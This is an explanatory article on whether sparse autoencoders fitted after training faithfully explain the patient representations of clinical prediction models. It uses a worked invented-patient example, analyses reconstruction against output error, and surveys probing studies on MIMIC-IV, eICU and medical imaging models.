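# Do Sparse Autoencoders Fitted After Training Explain a Clinical Model's Patient Representations?

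## Patient representations, sparse autoencoders and the disputed claim

A hospital's electronic health record contains dated entries for a patient's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results. A clinical prediction model is a neural network that reads this record and estimates the chance of a later event, such as death in hospital or a new diagnosis. The network first condenses the record into a list of numbers, called the patient representation. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone what information about the patient they contain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the numbers as a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a clinician recognises, such as kidney failure or sedation. They usually fit the SAE after training the prediction model, and critics object that explanations obtained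 this way reveal more about the networks than about the patient.

### From a record to a prediction

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, has had two stays in intensive care. During the first, her doctors entered codes for hypertension (401.9 in the ICD-9 classification of diagnoses) and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm (427.31). During the second, they entered codes for pneumonia (486), acute respiratory failure (518.81) and acute kidney failure (584.9). The model has to estimate the chance that she will be diagnosed with heart failure at her next visit.

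Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, use a common design for this task. The record x is a grid with one row for each visit and one column for each code in the vocabulary. Mrs Hale's grid has two rows, with two codes marked in the first and three in the second. The model looks up a learned vector for each code and adds the vectors within a visit, which gives one vector per visit. A transformer, a network in which each item of a sequence can draw on the others, combines the visits, and a final linear layer puts out 128 numbers. All of these steps belong to the encoder f, and the output is the patient representation:

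v = f(x)

The prediction head p then turns v into a probability p(v). Here the head is one linear layer followed by the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary training adjusts the encoder and head together until the predictions fit the patients' known outcomes.

Other models read single events instead of whole visits. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied one such model, FlatASCEND, which computes a vector at every event in the record. They averaged these vectors to get one per patient.

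Much of the evidence in this field comes from two databases. MIMIC-IV is a critical-care database from one hospital, with about 425,000 admissions in the version that Sainsbury and colleagues used. The eICU database covers more than 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose v has two coordinates instead of 128. If Mrs Hale's vector is v = (1.3, 0.4) and the head computes σ(v₁ + 0.5v₂ − 1), the sum inside the brackets is 0.5, so her predicted chance of heart failure is σ(0.5), or about 62%.

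The 1.3 in Mrs Hale's v can't be interpreted without knowing the rest of the vector and the directions the encoder uses. Suppose the encoder marks kidney failure by moving v along the direction (1, 0), respiratory failure along (0.6, 0.8) and a disturbed heart rhythm along (−0.6, 0.8). Mrs Hale's v is then one unit of kidney failure plus half a unit of respiratory failure. But a patient with healthy kidneys and about 2.2 units of respiratory failure would have the same first coordinate.

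Three directions cannot each have their own axis in a two-dimensional space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the general form of this idea the superposition hypothesis. It holds that networks encode many more features than they have dimensions, so a single coordinate takes part in several unrelated features. They stress that this is still a hypothesis.

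A second obstacle, which holds whether or not the hypothesis is true, is that a linear head depends on v only through a weighted sum. Rotating v and the head's weights in the same way changes every coordinate but leaves every prediction the same. The head's computation doesn't tie clinical meanings to the axes, so there is no reason to expect the axes to have them.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for the directions instead. It computes

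s = ReLU(Wv + b)

v̂ = Ds + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector s is the sparse code, with one activation for each feature. The columns of D are the dictionary, one direction per feature, and v̂ is the reconstruction of v. The code is usually longer than the vector it describes: Hu and colleagues go from 128 numbers to 256 features, and Sainsbury and colleagues from 384 to 3,072. Fitting chooses W, b, D and c to minimise, on average over patients,

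‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the activations, multiplied by λ. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking s and scaling up D to compensate.

For Mrs Hale, the SAE's dictionary is the three directions above, and c is zero. The rows of W are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−0.8, 0.6), and every entry of b is −0.1. Then Wv + b = (0.9, 0.4, −0.9), and applying ReLU gives s = (0.9, 0.4, 0), so kidney failure is strongly active, respiratory failure is weakly active and heart rhythm is off. The reconstruction is v̂ = (1.14, 0.32), with a squared error of 0.032. At λ = 0.3 the total loss is 0.032 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.422. A perfect reconstruction would need s = (1, 0.5, 0) and would have a higher loss, 0.45, because of a known defect of the penalty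 called the shrinkage effect.

The TopK variant avoids it by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of Wv + b and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance. With b = 0 and k = 2, Mrs Hale's code becomes (1, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. With k = 1, only the kidney failure feature stays active, and the squared error rises to 0.25. Sainsbury and colleagues allow 16 active features at a time.

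Researchers fit a post hoc SAE to a finished model. They freeze f and p, collect v for many patients and minimise the loss above. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) treat SAEs in medicine as post hoc tools for auditing a model and caution that the features cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

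### How a feature gets a clinical label

Fitting produces features that are numbered but not named. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the cases that activate it most. If nearly all the patients who most strongly activate the first feature have code 584.9, that feature gets the label "acute kidney failure". Sainsbury and colleagues ranked the recorded events behind each feature in this way. One feature responded mainly to high troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and also to a raised white cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the drugs that keep ventilated patients sedated.

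Researchers often use a language model to name the features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic method for text. The language model is shown examples with high and low activations and asked what the high ones share. It then marks further examples for that concept, and the researchers count how often its marks agree with the activations. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, gave a language model the raw measurements from the intensive-care episodes in which a feature was strongest. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied the same general approach beyond coded records. They fitted SAEs to representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results and obtained 4,285 features, some of which they labelled as cirrhosis, ascites and cholestasis.

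Hu and colleagues label features by their effect on the model's predictions. They set one feature's activation to zero, recompute the probability of every diagnosis code, and assign to the feature the codes whose probability changes by more than 0.05. For one feature in their case study, these were mostly generalised anxiety disorder and depressive disorder. Labels assigned this way can differ from labels based on the records that activate a feature.

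Either way, the label on Mrs Hale's first feature comes from other patients or from the model's outputs, not from looking up her chart. It carries over to her because her v points in a similar direction. The label can also depend on who writes it. In an example from Metzger and colleagues, a feature responds to chest pain, the ST segment of a heart tracing and troponin, and one physician might label it "myocardial infarction" while another might label it "unstable angina".

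### Measures of quality

Explained variance measures how much of the variation between patients survives in the reconstruction:

1 − E‖v − v̂‖² / E‖v − v̄‖²

where E is the average over patients and v̄ is the average representation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than giving every patient the average. In FlatASCEND on MIMIC-IV it fell from 1.000 at the input layer to 0.895 at the sixth.

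AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on v or on s to predict some property of the patient. If the probe reaches a high AUC, a weighted sum of the numbers in v or s is enough to recover the property. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read heart tracings, points out that a successful probe does not show whether the property is concentrated in a few features, or whether a second SAE would find it again.

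None of these measures shows whether an explanation is true of the model, a property the literature calls faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

If the head's weights in Mrs Hale's case changed from (1, 0.5) to (0.8, −0.6), respiratory failure would have no effect on the prediction, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Her sparse code would stay the same, with respiratory failure active. A cardiologist would probably still accept respiratory failure as a reason to expect heart failure, but it would not be a reason for this model's prediction.

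Yeo and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. To measure faithfulness, they delete the events that an explanation ranks highest and record how much the prediction changes. To measure plausibility, they compare the explanation with a standard organ failure score and ask four clinicians to rate the features. Faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

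### The claim and its three readings

Hu and colleagues object to post hoc SAEs in the introduction of their paper, where the objection helps motivate their own model, ExtraCare, which trains an SAE alongside the predictor. They write that researchers often use sparse models post hoc and that the resulting explanations are biased, "more reflective of model parameters than of patient records". They say this happens because post hoc fitting separates reconstruction from the training objective.

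The introduction asserts this bias without deriving or measuring it. The sentence cites Cunningham and co-authors (2023), but only for the words "post hoc". Cunningham and co-authors fitted SAEs to language models' representations. Their work documents the practice but is not evidence that it distorts explanations of patients.

The wording is also imprecise. Every coordinate of v depends on both the record and the encoder's weights, and there is no obvious scale for comparing their contributions. "Model parameters" might mean the predictor's weights or the SAE's. The sentence can be read as at least three different complaints, which require different evidence.

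Read most literally, the claim is that the explanation reflects the predictor's weights and not the record. For example, Mrs Hale's chart lists atrial fibrillation, but her sparse code does not reflect it. One can test for this by comparing explanations with patients' recorded diagnosis codes, or by using a linear probe to see whether those codes can still be recovered from s. A more direct test is to keep the weights fixed, delete 584.9 from the record, recompute v, and see whether the kidney feature's activation falls. A mismatch with the chart is not necessarily an SAE error. In this example, the encoder dropped the atrial fibrillation before the SAE was applied, so a faithful explanation should leave it out.

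The parameters at issue could instead be the SAE's own, in which case the explanation would reflect W and D rather than the predictor. To test this, one can refit the SAE from a different random start while holding the predictor and the records fixed. Features that do not reappear depend considerably on the fit. Features that do reappear may still play no part in the prediction, so one must also intervene, either by feeding v̂ to the head in place of v or by removing a single feature, and observe how the output changes.

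Finally, the explanation might reflect only the data and the architecture, and nothing the predictor learned. Even an encoder with random weights tends to give similar vectors to patients with similar codes, and an SAE might find a kidney feature there simply because kidney diagnoses recur in the records. The control is to fit the same SAE to an untrained copy of the model and compare the features. This worry has a precedent in 2018 work, cited by Barez and colleagues, which found that some methods for highlighting important inputs were insensitive to the model's parameters. But this complaint is nearly the opposite of the literal one, because the problem here is that explanations depend too little on what the model learned. If trained and untrained models gave equally readable features, that would count against both post hoc SAEs and the sentence as Hu and colleagues wrote it.

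## What follows from separating reconstruction from the training objective

Hu and colleagues do not describe in detail how separating reconstruction from the training objective would bias an explanation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues had already made a fuller argument for language models in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), and it applies to patient representations with few changes.

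1. A post hoc SAE learns only from the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Neither term contains the patient's outcome or the prediction head.
2. When the SAE cannot rebuild v exactly, dropping a direction adds the variance of v along that direction to the error. Directions in which patients vary little are therefore the cheapest to drop.
3. A direction matters to the prediction in so far as the output changes when v moves along it.
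4. Nothing makes the ranking by variance agree with the ranking by effect on the output.
5. A post hoc SAE can therefore omit directions on which the prediction depends, and spend features on directions that barely affect it.

The premise about variance is exact when the reconstruction must use the same few directions for every patient. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) analyses this simplified problem. A sparse code, however, can use different directions for different patients. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a rare diagnosis that moves v by 3 units, and 40 in a hundred have a common one that moves it by 1. The variances are about 0.09 and 0.24, so a fixed set of directions would favour the common diagnosis. A TopK code with a feature for each would select the rare diagnosis first in a patient who has both, because its activation is larger. But the dictionary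 has to contain a feature for the rare diagnosis, and that feature does little to lower the average error because it helps with only one patient in a hundred.

Braun and colleagues also concede that the argument would fail if the network's activations were built from a small, finite set of true features. An SAE would then find those features, and minimising reconstruction error would lead to the functionally important ones. The problem arises when there are more candidate features than the SAE has room for.

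### From reconstruction error to output error

Let z(v) be the logit, the number that the head computes before applying the sigmoid. Let g be the gradient of z at v, which lists how fast the logit changes as each coordinate of v changes. A first-order Taylor expansion around v gives

z(v̂) ≈ z(v) + g·(v̂ − v)

and so the change in the logit when v̂ replaces v is

z(v) − z(v̂) ≈ g·(v − v̂)

For a linear head, g is the weight vector and the two sides are equal. Multiplying the change in the logit by P(1 − P), where P is the original probability, gives the approximate change in the predicted probability.

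The reconstruction loss depends only on the length of v − v̂, but the output error also depends on the angle between v − v̂ and g. For a given length, the size of the output error can range from zero to ‖g‖‖v − v̂‖.

For Mrs Hale, g is (1, 0.5), and the SAE with the sparsity penalty reconstructed her v = (1.3, 0.4) as (1.14, 0.32). The difference is (0.16, 0.08), so the logit falls by 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3, and her predicted chance of heart failure falls from 62% to 57%. This error points in the same direction as g, so no error of the same length would change the logit more. A reconstruction of (1.38, 0.24) would have the same squared error, 0.032, but would leave the logit at exactly 0.5.

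With a linear head, the same quantity tells us how much of a prediction the features leave unexplained. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of the dictionary, then

z(v) = constant + s₁(g·d₁) + s₂(g·d₂) + … + g·(v − v̂)

Mrs Hale's kidney feature contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the logit, and her respiratory feature 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. With the constant of −1, these add up to 0.3. The remaining 0.2 of the logit comes from no feature, so an explanation that listed her two active features would omit it.

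Language models have many nonlinear layers after the point where researchers attach an SAE, so the formula is only an approximation there. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested it in GPT-2 by adding random perturbations to the model's internal activations and recording how much its prediction loss changed. The length of a perturbation was only weakly correlated with its effect. The first-order estimate predicted the effect better, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. The effect of a perturbation could vary by as much as a thousandfold depending on its direction. A clinical model with a linear head doesn't need this test, but there too the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its length.

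### Two directions with opposite rankings

Suppose v = (a, b), where a and b are uncorrelated, average zero across patients, and have variances 99 and 1. For example, a might track how long and detailed the record is, and b might track strain on the heart. The logit is 3b, so g = (0, 3).

Suppose first that the reconstruction keeps only a. Then v̂ = (a, 0), which explains 99% of the variance. The output error is 3b, the entire logit. Every patient gets a logit of 0 and a predicted chance of 50%, so the AUC drops to 0.5.

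If the reconstruction keeps only b, then v̂ = (0, b), which explains 1% of the variance but gives zero output error for every patient. A patient with b = 1 still gets a predicted chance of about 95%, and a patient with b = −1 still gets about 5%.

Someone choosing between these reconstructions by explained variance would pick the useless one. This conflict arises only because the reconstruction is limited to one direction. If it could use two, it would keep both.

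It might seem enough to ask the SAE to preserve whatever a linear model could read from v. Deshpande's analysis shows why this doesn't settle the matter. He fits ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty r on large weights, separately to the original vectors and to the reconstructions, and measures how far their predictions differ. If all possible targets count equally, dropping a direction with variance σ² costs

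(σ² / (σ² + r))²

With r = 1, dropping a increases the loss by 0.98 and dropping b increases it by 0.25. The ratio falls from 99 to about 4, but a still ranks first. The order reverses only if targets that depend on b get more than about 3.9 times the weight of those that depend on a. The loss therefore has to include information about which readouts matter, which a general aim of preserving information does not provide.

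### How much a high explained variance guarantees

The example is extreme by design. For a linear head one can say how extreme a case has to be. Let R² be the explained variance of the reconstruction, and let ρ be the share of v's total variance that lies along g. Then

(average squared output error) / (variance of the logit) ≤ (1 − R²) / ρ

The average squared output error is at most ‖g‖² times the average squared reconstruction error. The variance of the logit is ‖g‖² times ρ times the total variance of v. Dividing the first by the second gives the bound.

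In the two-direction example ρ is 0.01, so a reconstruction with an R² of 0.99 could lose all the variation in the logit. With an R² of 0.999, it could lose at most 10%. If half the variance lay along g, a reconstruction with an R² of 0.99 could lose at most 2%. At FlatASCEND's sixth layer, where the explained variance is 0.895, the reconstruction could lose all the variation in a linear readout whose direction carried less than about a tenth of the layer's variance.

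This is a worst case, and the actual error can be far smaller if v − v̂ is nearly perpendicular to g. The decoupling argument shows that a serious mismatch is possible, but it doesn't establish its size in any particular model. To measure that, one has to compute g and ρ, or feed v̂ to the head and see how the predictions change.

### Activations already carry the training objective

The most disputable premise is that nothing makes the ranking of directions by variance agree with their ranking by importance. The post hoc loss has no term that makes them agree, but the SAE learns from the outputs of a trained encoder, and training may already have given the most variance to the directions that matter.

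*Neural collapse*, an idealised case, fully supports this reply. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents this pattern, which appears when training continues long after a classifier fits its training data. The final representations of all cases in a class converge on the class average, and the head's weight vectors line up with those averages. In this limit, all the remaining variance is between classes, which is exactly what the head uses. An encoder for the two-direction example would have shrunk *a* to nothing. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, expresses the limit as a ratio of within-class to between-class variation that goes to zero. But clinical outcomes are noisy, so two patients with nearly identical records can have different outcomes. A model that fitted both perfectly would probably predict badly for new patients, so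 few clinical models are likely to get close to the limit.

A weaker form of the reply concerns the encoder's weights. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that a trained layer stretches its input along the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. Specifically, it proposes that WᵀW is proportional to the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where W holds the layer's weights and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. If this held generally, each layer would amplify the directions that matter to the prediction, and those directions would gain variance in the vectors the SAE receives.

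*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version of the relation for the first layer of a linear network with L layers, in which the gradient matrix is raised to the power 1/L, given suitable starting weights. If the output's squared sensitivity to one direction is 100 times its squared sensitivity to another, the first layer of a two-layer linear network stretches the first direction 10 times as much, also measured in squares, and that of a four-layer network only about 3 times as much. The paper also gives examples of nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well and violate the relation. A transformer that reads patient records is nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover it. Even where the relation holds, the variance of v also depends on how much the inputs vary.

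Olmo and colleagues found similar evidence in GPT-2. They compared the gradient along random directions with the gradient along differences between pairs of real activations. From the third layer onwards, the model's loss was more sensitive along the real differences. This suggests that the directions in which activations vary are related to the output, but it doesn't show that a direction's effect is proportional to its variance.

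Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, fine-tuned a small protein language model on 522 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to predict their melting temperatures. They then fitted an SAE to the model's representations of 100,000 other sequences. The SAE's loss contained no temperatures, but they note that its code is still "not independent" of the fine-tuning, because fine-tuning had shaped the vectors the SAE learned from. They trained one new linear readout on the sparse code and another on the dense vectors, and the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.993. The correlation was 0.890 for an SAE fitted to the model before fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which they say concentrated the representation in fewer, task-relevant directions.

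In the same study, the sparse readout ranked the test nanobodies about as well as the dense one after fine-tuning (rank correlations of 0.787 and 0.780) and better before fine-tuning (0.739 and 0.695). Because a new readout on a sparse code can outperform the dense readout it is supposed to match, accuracy after refitting is a poor measure of fidelity. Agreement between predictions is better evidence, but it still concerns a new readout and not the model's original head.

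The best evidence against the reply is a controlled experiment by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), described in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to report two properties of a string of binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly on held-out data, and its last layer read both linearly from the same representation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of this work, reports that the easy property accounts for over 50% of the variance of that representation and the hard one for about 5%.

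The mismatch remained even though training had shaped this representation for both tasks. The network learned the easy property first, and properties learned first tend to take up more variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also found similar biases towards properties that were more common in the data, and the biases generally persisted across optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation.

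If clinical models behave similarly, a common and simple diagnosis would account for most of v, while a rare one, or an interaction between a drug and kidney function, would account for little of it even if the prediction relied on both. This is a conjecture, since these experiments used artificial inputs, but it makes the reply an incomplete defence of post hoc SAEs. Training brings the two rankings closer together, but how closely they agree probably varies from one clinical property to another within the same model.

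### Letting the encoder train too

Joint training can remove the mismatch in the two-direction example, because the encoder can change v. If it multiplies a by t, the variance of a becomes 99t², while the logit stays at 3b. Once t falls below about 0.1, b has more variance than a, and the SAE that minimises reconstruction error keeps b. At t = 0, keeping b minimises both losses, because it explains all the variance and reproduces every logit.

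But the new encoder no longer records a. Predictions of this outcome are the same, but v now lacks the information needed to predict a second outcome that depends on a. The SAE describes the new model accurately, but it describes the old one no better than before. A hospital that already uses the old model therefore can't audit it by training a different one.

The reconstruction loss in a jointly trained model can also fall merely because v shrinks. If the encoder divides all of v by 10 and the head multiplies its weights by 10, the predictions stay the same and the squared reconstruction error can fall a hundredfold. Explained variance doesn't change under this rescaling, so it is a safer measure for comparing joint and post hoc SAEs.

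The word "joint" refers to two arrangements, and researchers can also use the head to train the SAE without changing the predictor. The table compares these designs.

| Design | What trains the SAE or sparse layer | What trains the encoder and head at that stage | Does the predictor change? | Does the prediction pass through s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc SAE | Reconstruction error and sparsity penalty | Nothing; both are frozen | No | No |
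| End-to-end SAE | Change in the output when v̂ replaces v, and sparsity penalty | Nothing; both are frozen | No | Only while v̂ replaces v during fitting or testing |
| Joint side branch | Reconstruction error and sparsity penalty | Prediction loss trains both; reconstruction error and sparsity penalty also train the encoder | Yes | No |
| Joint bottleneck | Prediction loss, with a sparsity penalty or a fixed number of active features | Prediction loss trains both; any sparsity penalty also trains the encoder | Yes | Yes |

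ExtraCare uses the side branch as its basic design and adds a further loss to separate differences between hospitals or periods. Its prediction loss depends on the encoder and the head but not on the SAE's weights, so it influences the dictionary only by shaping v, as it does with a post hoc SAE. Joint training also lets the reconstruction error influence the encoder, which can make v easier to reconstruct. But the head still takes v as input, the output error is still g·(v − v̂), and joint training does not force that error to be small.

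End-to-end training targets the output error directly. Braun and colleagues freeze the language model, replace the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and penalise the difference between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones. In the two-direction example, an SAE trained this way would keep b. Braun and colleagues warn that the model's later layers may produce matching outputs through different computations. To discourage this, one version of their loss also penalises differences in those layers' activations.

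A clinical model with a single outcome raises a further difficulty for this design. Its logit depends on only one direction of v, so an end-to-end SAE could reproduce every logit with two features, one pointing along g and one pointing the opposite way. These features would mean only "higher risk" and "lower risk". Matching the output is therefore not enough to give a clinician a useful account of the patient, and some pressure to reconstruct v may be worth keeping. A language model needs a larger dictionary because it scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and a model that predicts hundreds of diagnoses is somewhere in between.

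A bottleneck makes the sparse code part of the predictor. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, build language models this way by keeping only the largest activations in most layers. They do so because, when a post hoc SAE has no feature for a concept, it is unclear whether the SAE failed to find the concept or the model never represented it. When the head receives only the sparse code s, information missing from s can't affect the prediction, and there is no reconstruction error to carry it. However, the encoder before the bottleneck remains as opaque as before, and it could compute the risk first and pass on only "higher risk" and "lower risk" features.

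There are other designs besides these four. Olmo and colleagues keep the reconstruction loss but use gradients to help choose which features are active. *ClasSAE* (2026) trains the dictionary together with a matrix that links features to known classes, so researchers don't have to match features to concepts afterwards. Fitting a dictionary to a task is older than SAEs for neural networks. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) cites work in which dictionaries tuned to a task did better at it than those tuned only to the data, though they were much harder to optimise. Using known labels to audit a clinical model carries its own risk, because a feature trained to match recorded kidney failure may follow the diagnosis in the chart even where the model's prediction does not.

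### The conclusion under each reading of the claim

The decoupling argument does not support the literal claim that post hoc explanations reflect the predictor's weights more than the patient's record. An explanation of a model should depend on the model's weights, because a different model may arrive at the same prediction in a different way. After training, the encoder and the SAE are the same for every patient, so any difference between Mrs Hale's code and another patient's must come from their records.

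The separation can cause an SAE to lose part of the record, such as a rare diagnosis that v contains but that contributes little variance. The SAE instead keeps some other variation among patients' representations, which also comes from their records. Joint training would not obviously fix this. In the two-direction example, the two losses came to agree when the encoder deleted a, which was information about the patient. In both designs, the reconstruction loss compares v̂ with v, not with the record.

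The argument is stronger if it is about the SAE's own parameters. Deshpande proves, with a two-dimensional example, that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally sparse codes while each preserves a linear readout that the other distorts. When such solutions have the same loss, the SAE's random starting weights or settings may determine which one results. Whether an explanation includes a reason for the prediction could then depend on how the SAE was fitted. Joint training does not automatically remove this problem, because a side branch has its own starting weights and settings. Measuring how often this happens requires repeated fits.

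The features may also reflect only the data and the architecture. Braun and colleagues draw nearly this conclusion from the same separation that Hu and colleagues cite. They warn that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the computation in the network, and Olmo and colleagues share the concern. Hu and colleagues attribute too much influence to the model and too little to the data, while the other two groups do the reverse. The separation alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it shows only what the SAE's loss leaves out. The protein study offers some evidence against the dataset explanation. The features with the largest weights tracked melting temperature in the fine-tuned model, but their counterparts in the pre-trained model showed no clear relation to it. However, the pre-trained model had already learned from millions of protein sequences, so the comparison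 isolates the effect of fine-tuning and does not show what an SAE would find in an untrained network.

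## Probing studies: what sparse codes of clinical models retain

Several research groups have fitted SAEs to already trained medical models and examined their codes. Such experiments can show that the code retains information about the patient, that a reader can name the features, or that the original predictor uses them. An SAE explains a prediction only if the predictor uses the features, but most published results concern whether the code retains patient information and whether readers can name the features.

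### Predicting outcomes from the code

Sainsbury and colleagues give the most detailed results for patient records. Their model, FlatASCEND, is a small transformer with 14.5 million parameters, and its input consists of events such as a creatinine result in the middle fifth of values or a dose of noradrenaline. They fitted a separate SAE at each of ten points: the input, the output of each of the eight layers, and the final normalisation step. They computed the sparse code at every event, averaged the codes over each patient's record, and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict death. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on averages of the dense vectors.

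With whole records, the sparse codes predicted death better than the dense vectors did, but the dense vectors predicted length of stay better. However, a whole record can reveal the outcome, because it includes the patient's last hours and FlatASCEND's vocabulary has an event for death. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore also gave the probes only the events before a fixed time, and the sparse codes lost their advantage in every dataset.

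| Dataset | Events used | AUC, sparse code | AUC, dense vector | Share of above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 98% |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 81% |
| INSPECT (outpatients) | First year, for deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 66% |

The last column is the ratio of the two AUCs after subtracting 0.5, the AUC of guessing, from each. The sparse code lost little of the dense vector's AUC above chance on eICU, but a third of it on INSPECT.

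On MIMIC-IV, a probe that used only the relative frequency of each type of event in the record scored 0.864, better than the sparse code but worse than the dense vector. So the encoder had kept information about the risk of death that the probe could no longer read after the SAE. On eICU, the sparse code scored higher than the event frequencies, 0.871 to 0.827. A more flexible probe might recover some of what seems to be missing on MIMIC-IV. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out in a summary of research on probing that a failed linear probe shows only that a property is not linearly readable at that point in the model.

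Sparse codes probably did better on whole records because Sainsbury and colleagues applied the SAE to each event before averaging. Suppose a record has 300 events, and one of them occurs only when a patient is dying. If a sparse feature responds to that event alone, its average is above zero for patients who died and exactly zero for everyone else, so a linear probe can separate the two groups by giving the feature a large weight. In the dense average, the same event makes up one three-hundredth of the total, and the other 299 events add varying amounts along the same direction. The sparse probe can therefore detect single telltale events. The first 48 hours contain fewer of these events, and the risk depends more on how abnormal many different results are.

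When Sainsbury and colleagues raised the SAE's limit from 16 active features per event to 128, the whole-record AUC for death rose from 0.929 to 0.960, but the R² for length of stay fell from 0.133 to −0.152, which is worse than predicting the average stay for everyone. A shortage of active features can't explain that drop, though a limit of 16 does leave little room for small differences. The probe may be partly responsible, since it fits 3,072 weights to the sparse code and only 384 to the dense vector. Sainsbury and colleagues present the pattern as an observation about one architecture, one way of averaging and very simple probes.

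### Retention in images and text

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) took representations of 909,873 two-dimensional images from CT and MRI scans from two frozen models: BiomedParse, trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They used Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small set of features has to reconstruct the vector alone and larger sets then add detail. They explain that they nested the features this way because ordinary TopK SAEs tend to produce only fine-grained features and neglect broader clinical concepts.

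Wesp and colleagues report that ten features recovered 87.8% of the dense vector's performance on anatomical classification for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages are ratios of AUCs, which overstate what the features retain because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The dense BiomedParse vectors had an AUC of 0.907, so the ten features reached about 0.80, and guessing would have scored 55% on the same measure. Counting only performance above chance, the ten features kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3. That is still a lot for ten features out of thousands, but it is closer to the INSPECT result than the published percentages are.

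In the same experiments, explained variance was a poor guide to clinical content. R² was higher for BiomedParse (0.890 to 0.941) than for DINOv3 (0.649 to 0.841), yet the best sparse codes kept 90.2% of the AUC for BiomedParse and 93.0% for DINOv3. An SAE can also reconstruct vectors well when they contain little clinical information. For an untrained copy of BiomedParse, R² reached 0.915, but the AUC never exceeded 0.651.

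For text, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested whether SAEs retain more when fitted to data from a single field. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2, an open language model from Google, and about 195,000 medical questions, mostly from examinations. Their SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs fitted to general text. A linear map from the original vector also predicted their reconstruction error less well, which suggests that they missed fewer linear features. These results support the earlier argument that a dictionary of limited size favours features that are common in its training data. However, these questions are not patient records, and explained variance has the weakness just described.

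*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, examines a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV records. It reports that the activations of the sparse features aligned with held-out groups of ICD diagnoses, and that the features were organised by how common they were. A code of this kind clearly carries information about the patient's record, which counts against the most literal reading of the claim by Hu and colleagues. The test compares features with diagnoses, not with the model's predictions, so it does not show what the model does with the information.

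### Naming the features

In FlatASCEND, deeper features are harder to name. At the input, 45.7% of the features responded to a single type of event. At the sixth layer only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types from several clinical categories. Names for input features are less useful, however, because a feature that responds only to warfarin repeats an entry already in the chart. The deeper features show how the model groups events, but a short label fits them less well. One sixth-layer feature on MIMIC-IV responded to 32 types of event, mainly very high white cell counts, together with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It could reasonably be named either "infection" or "septic shock".

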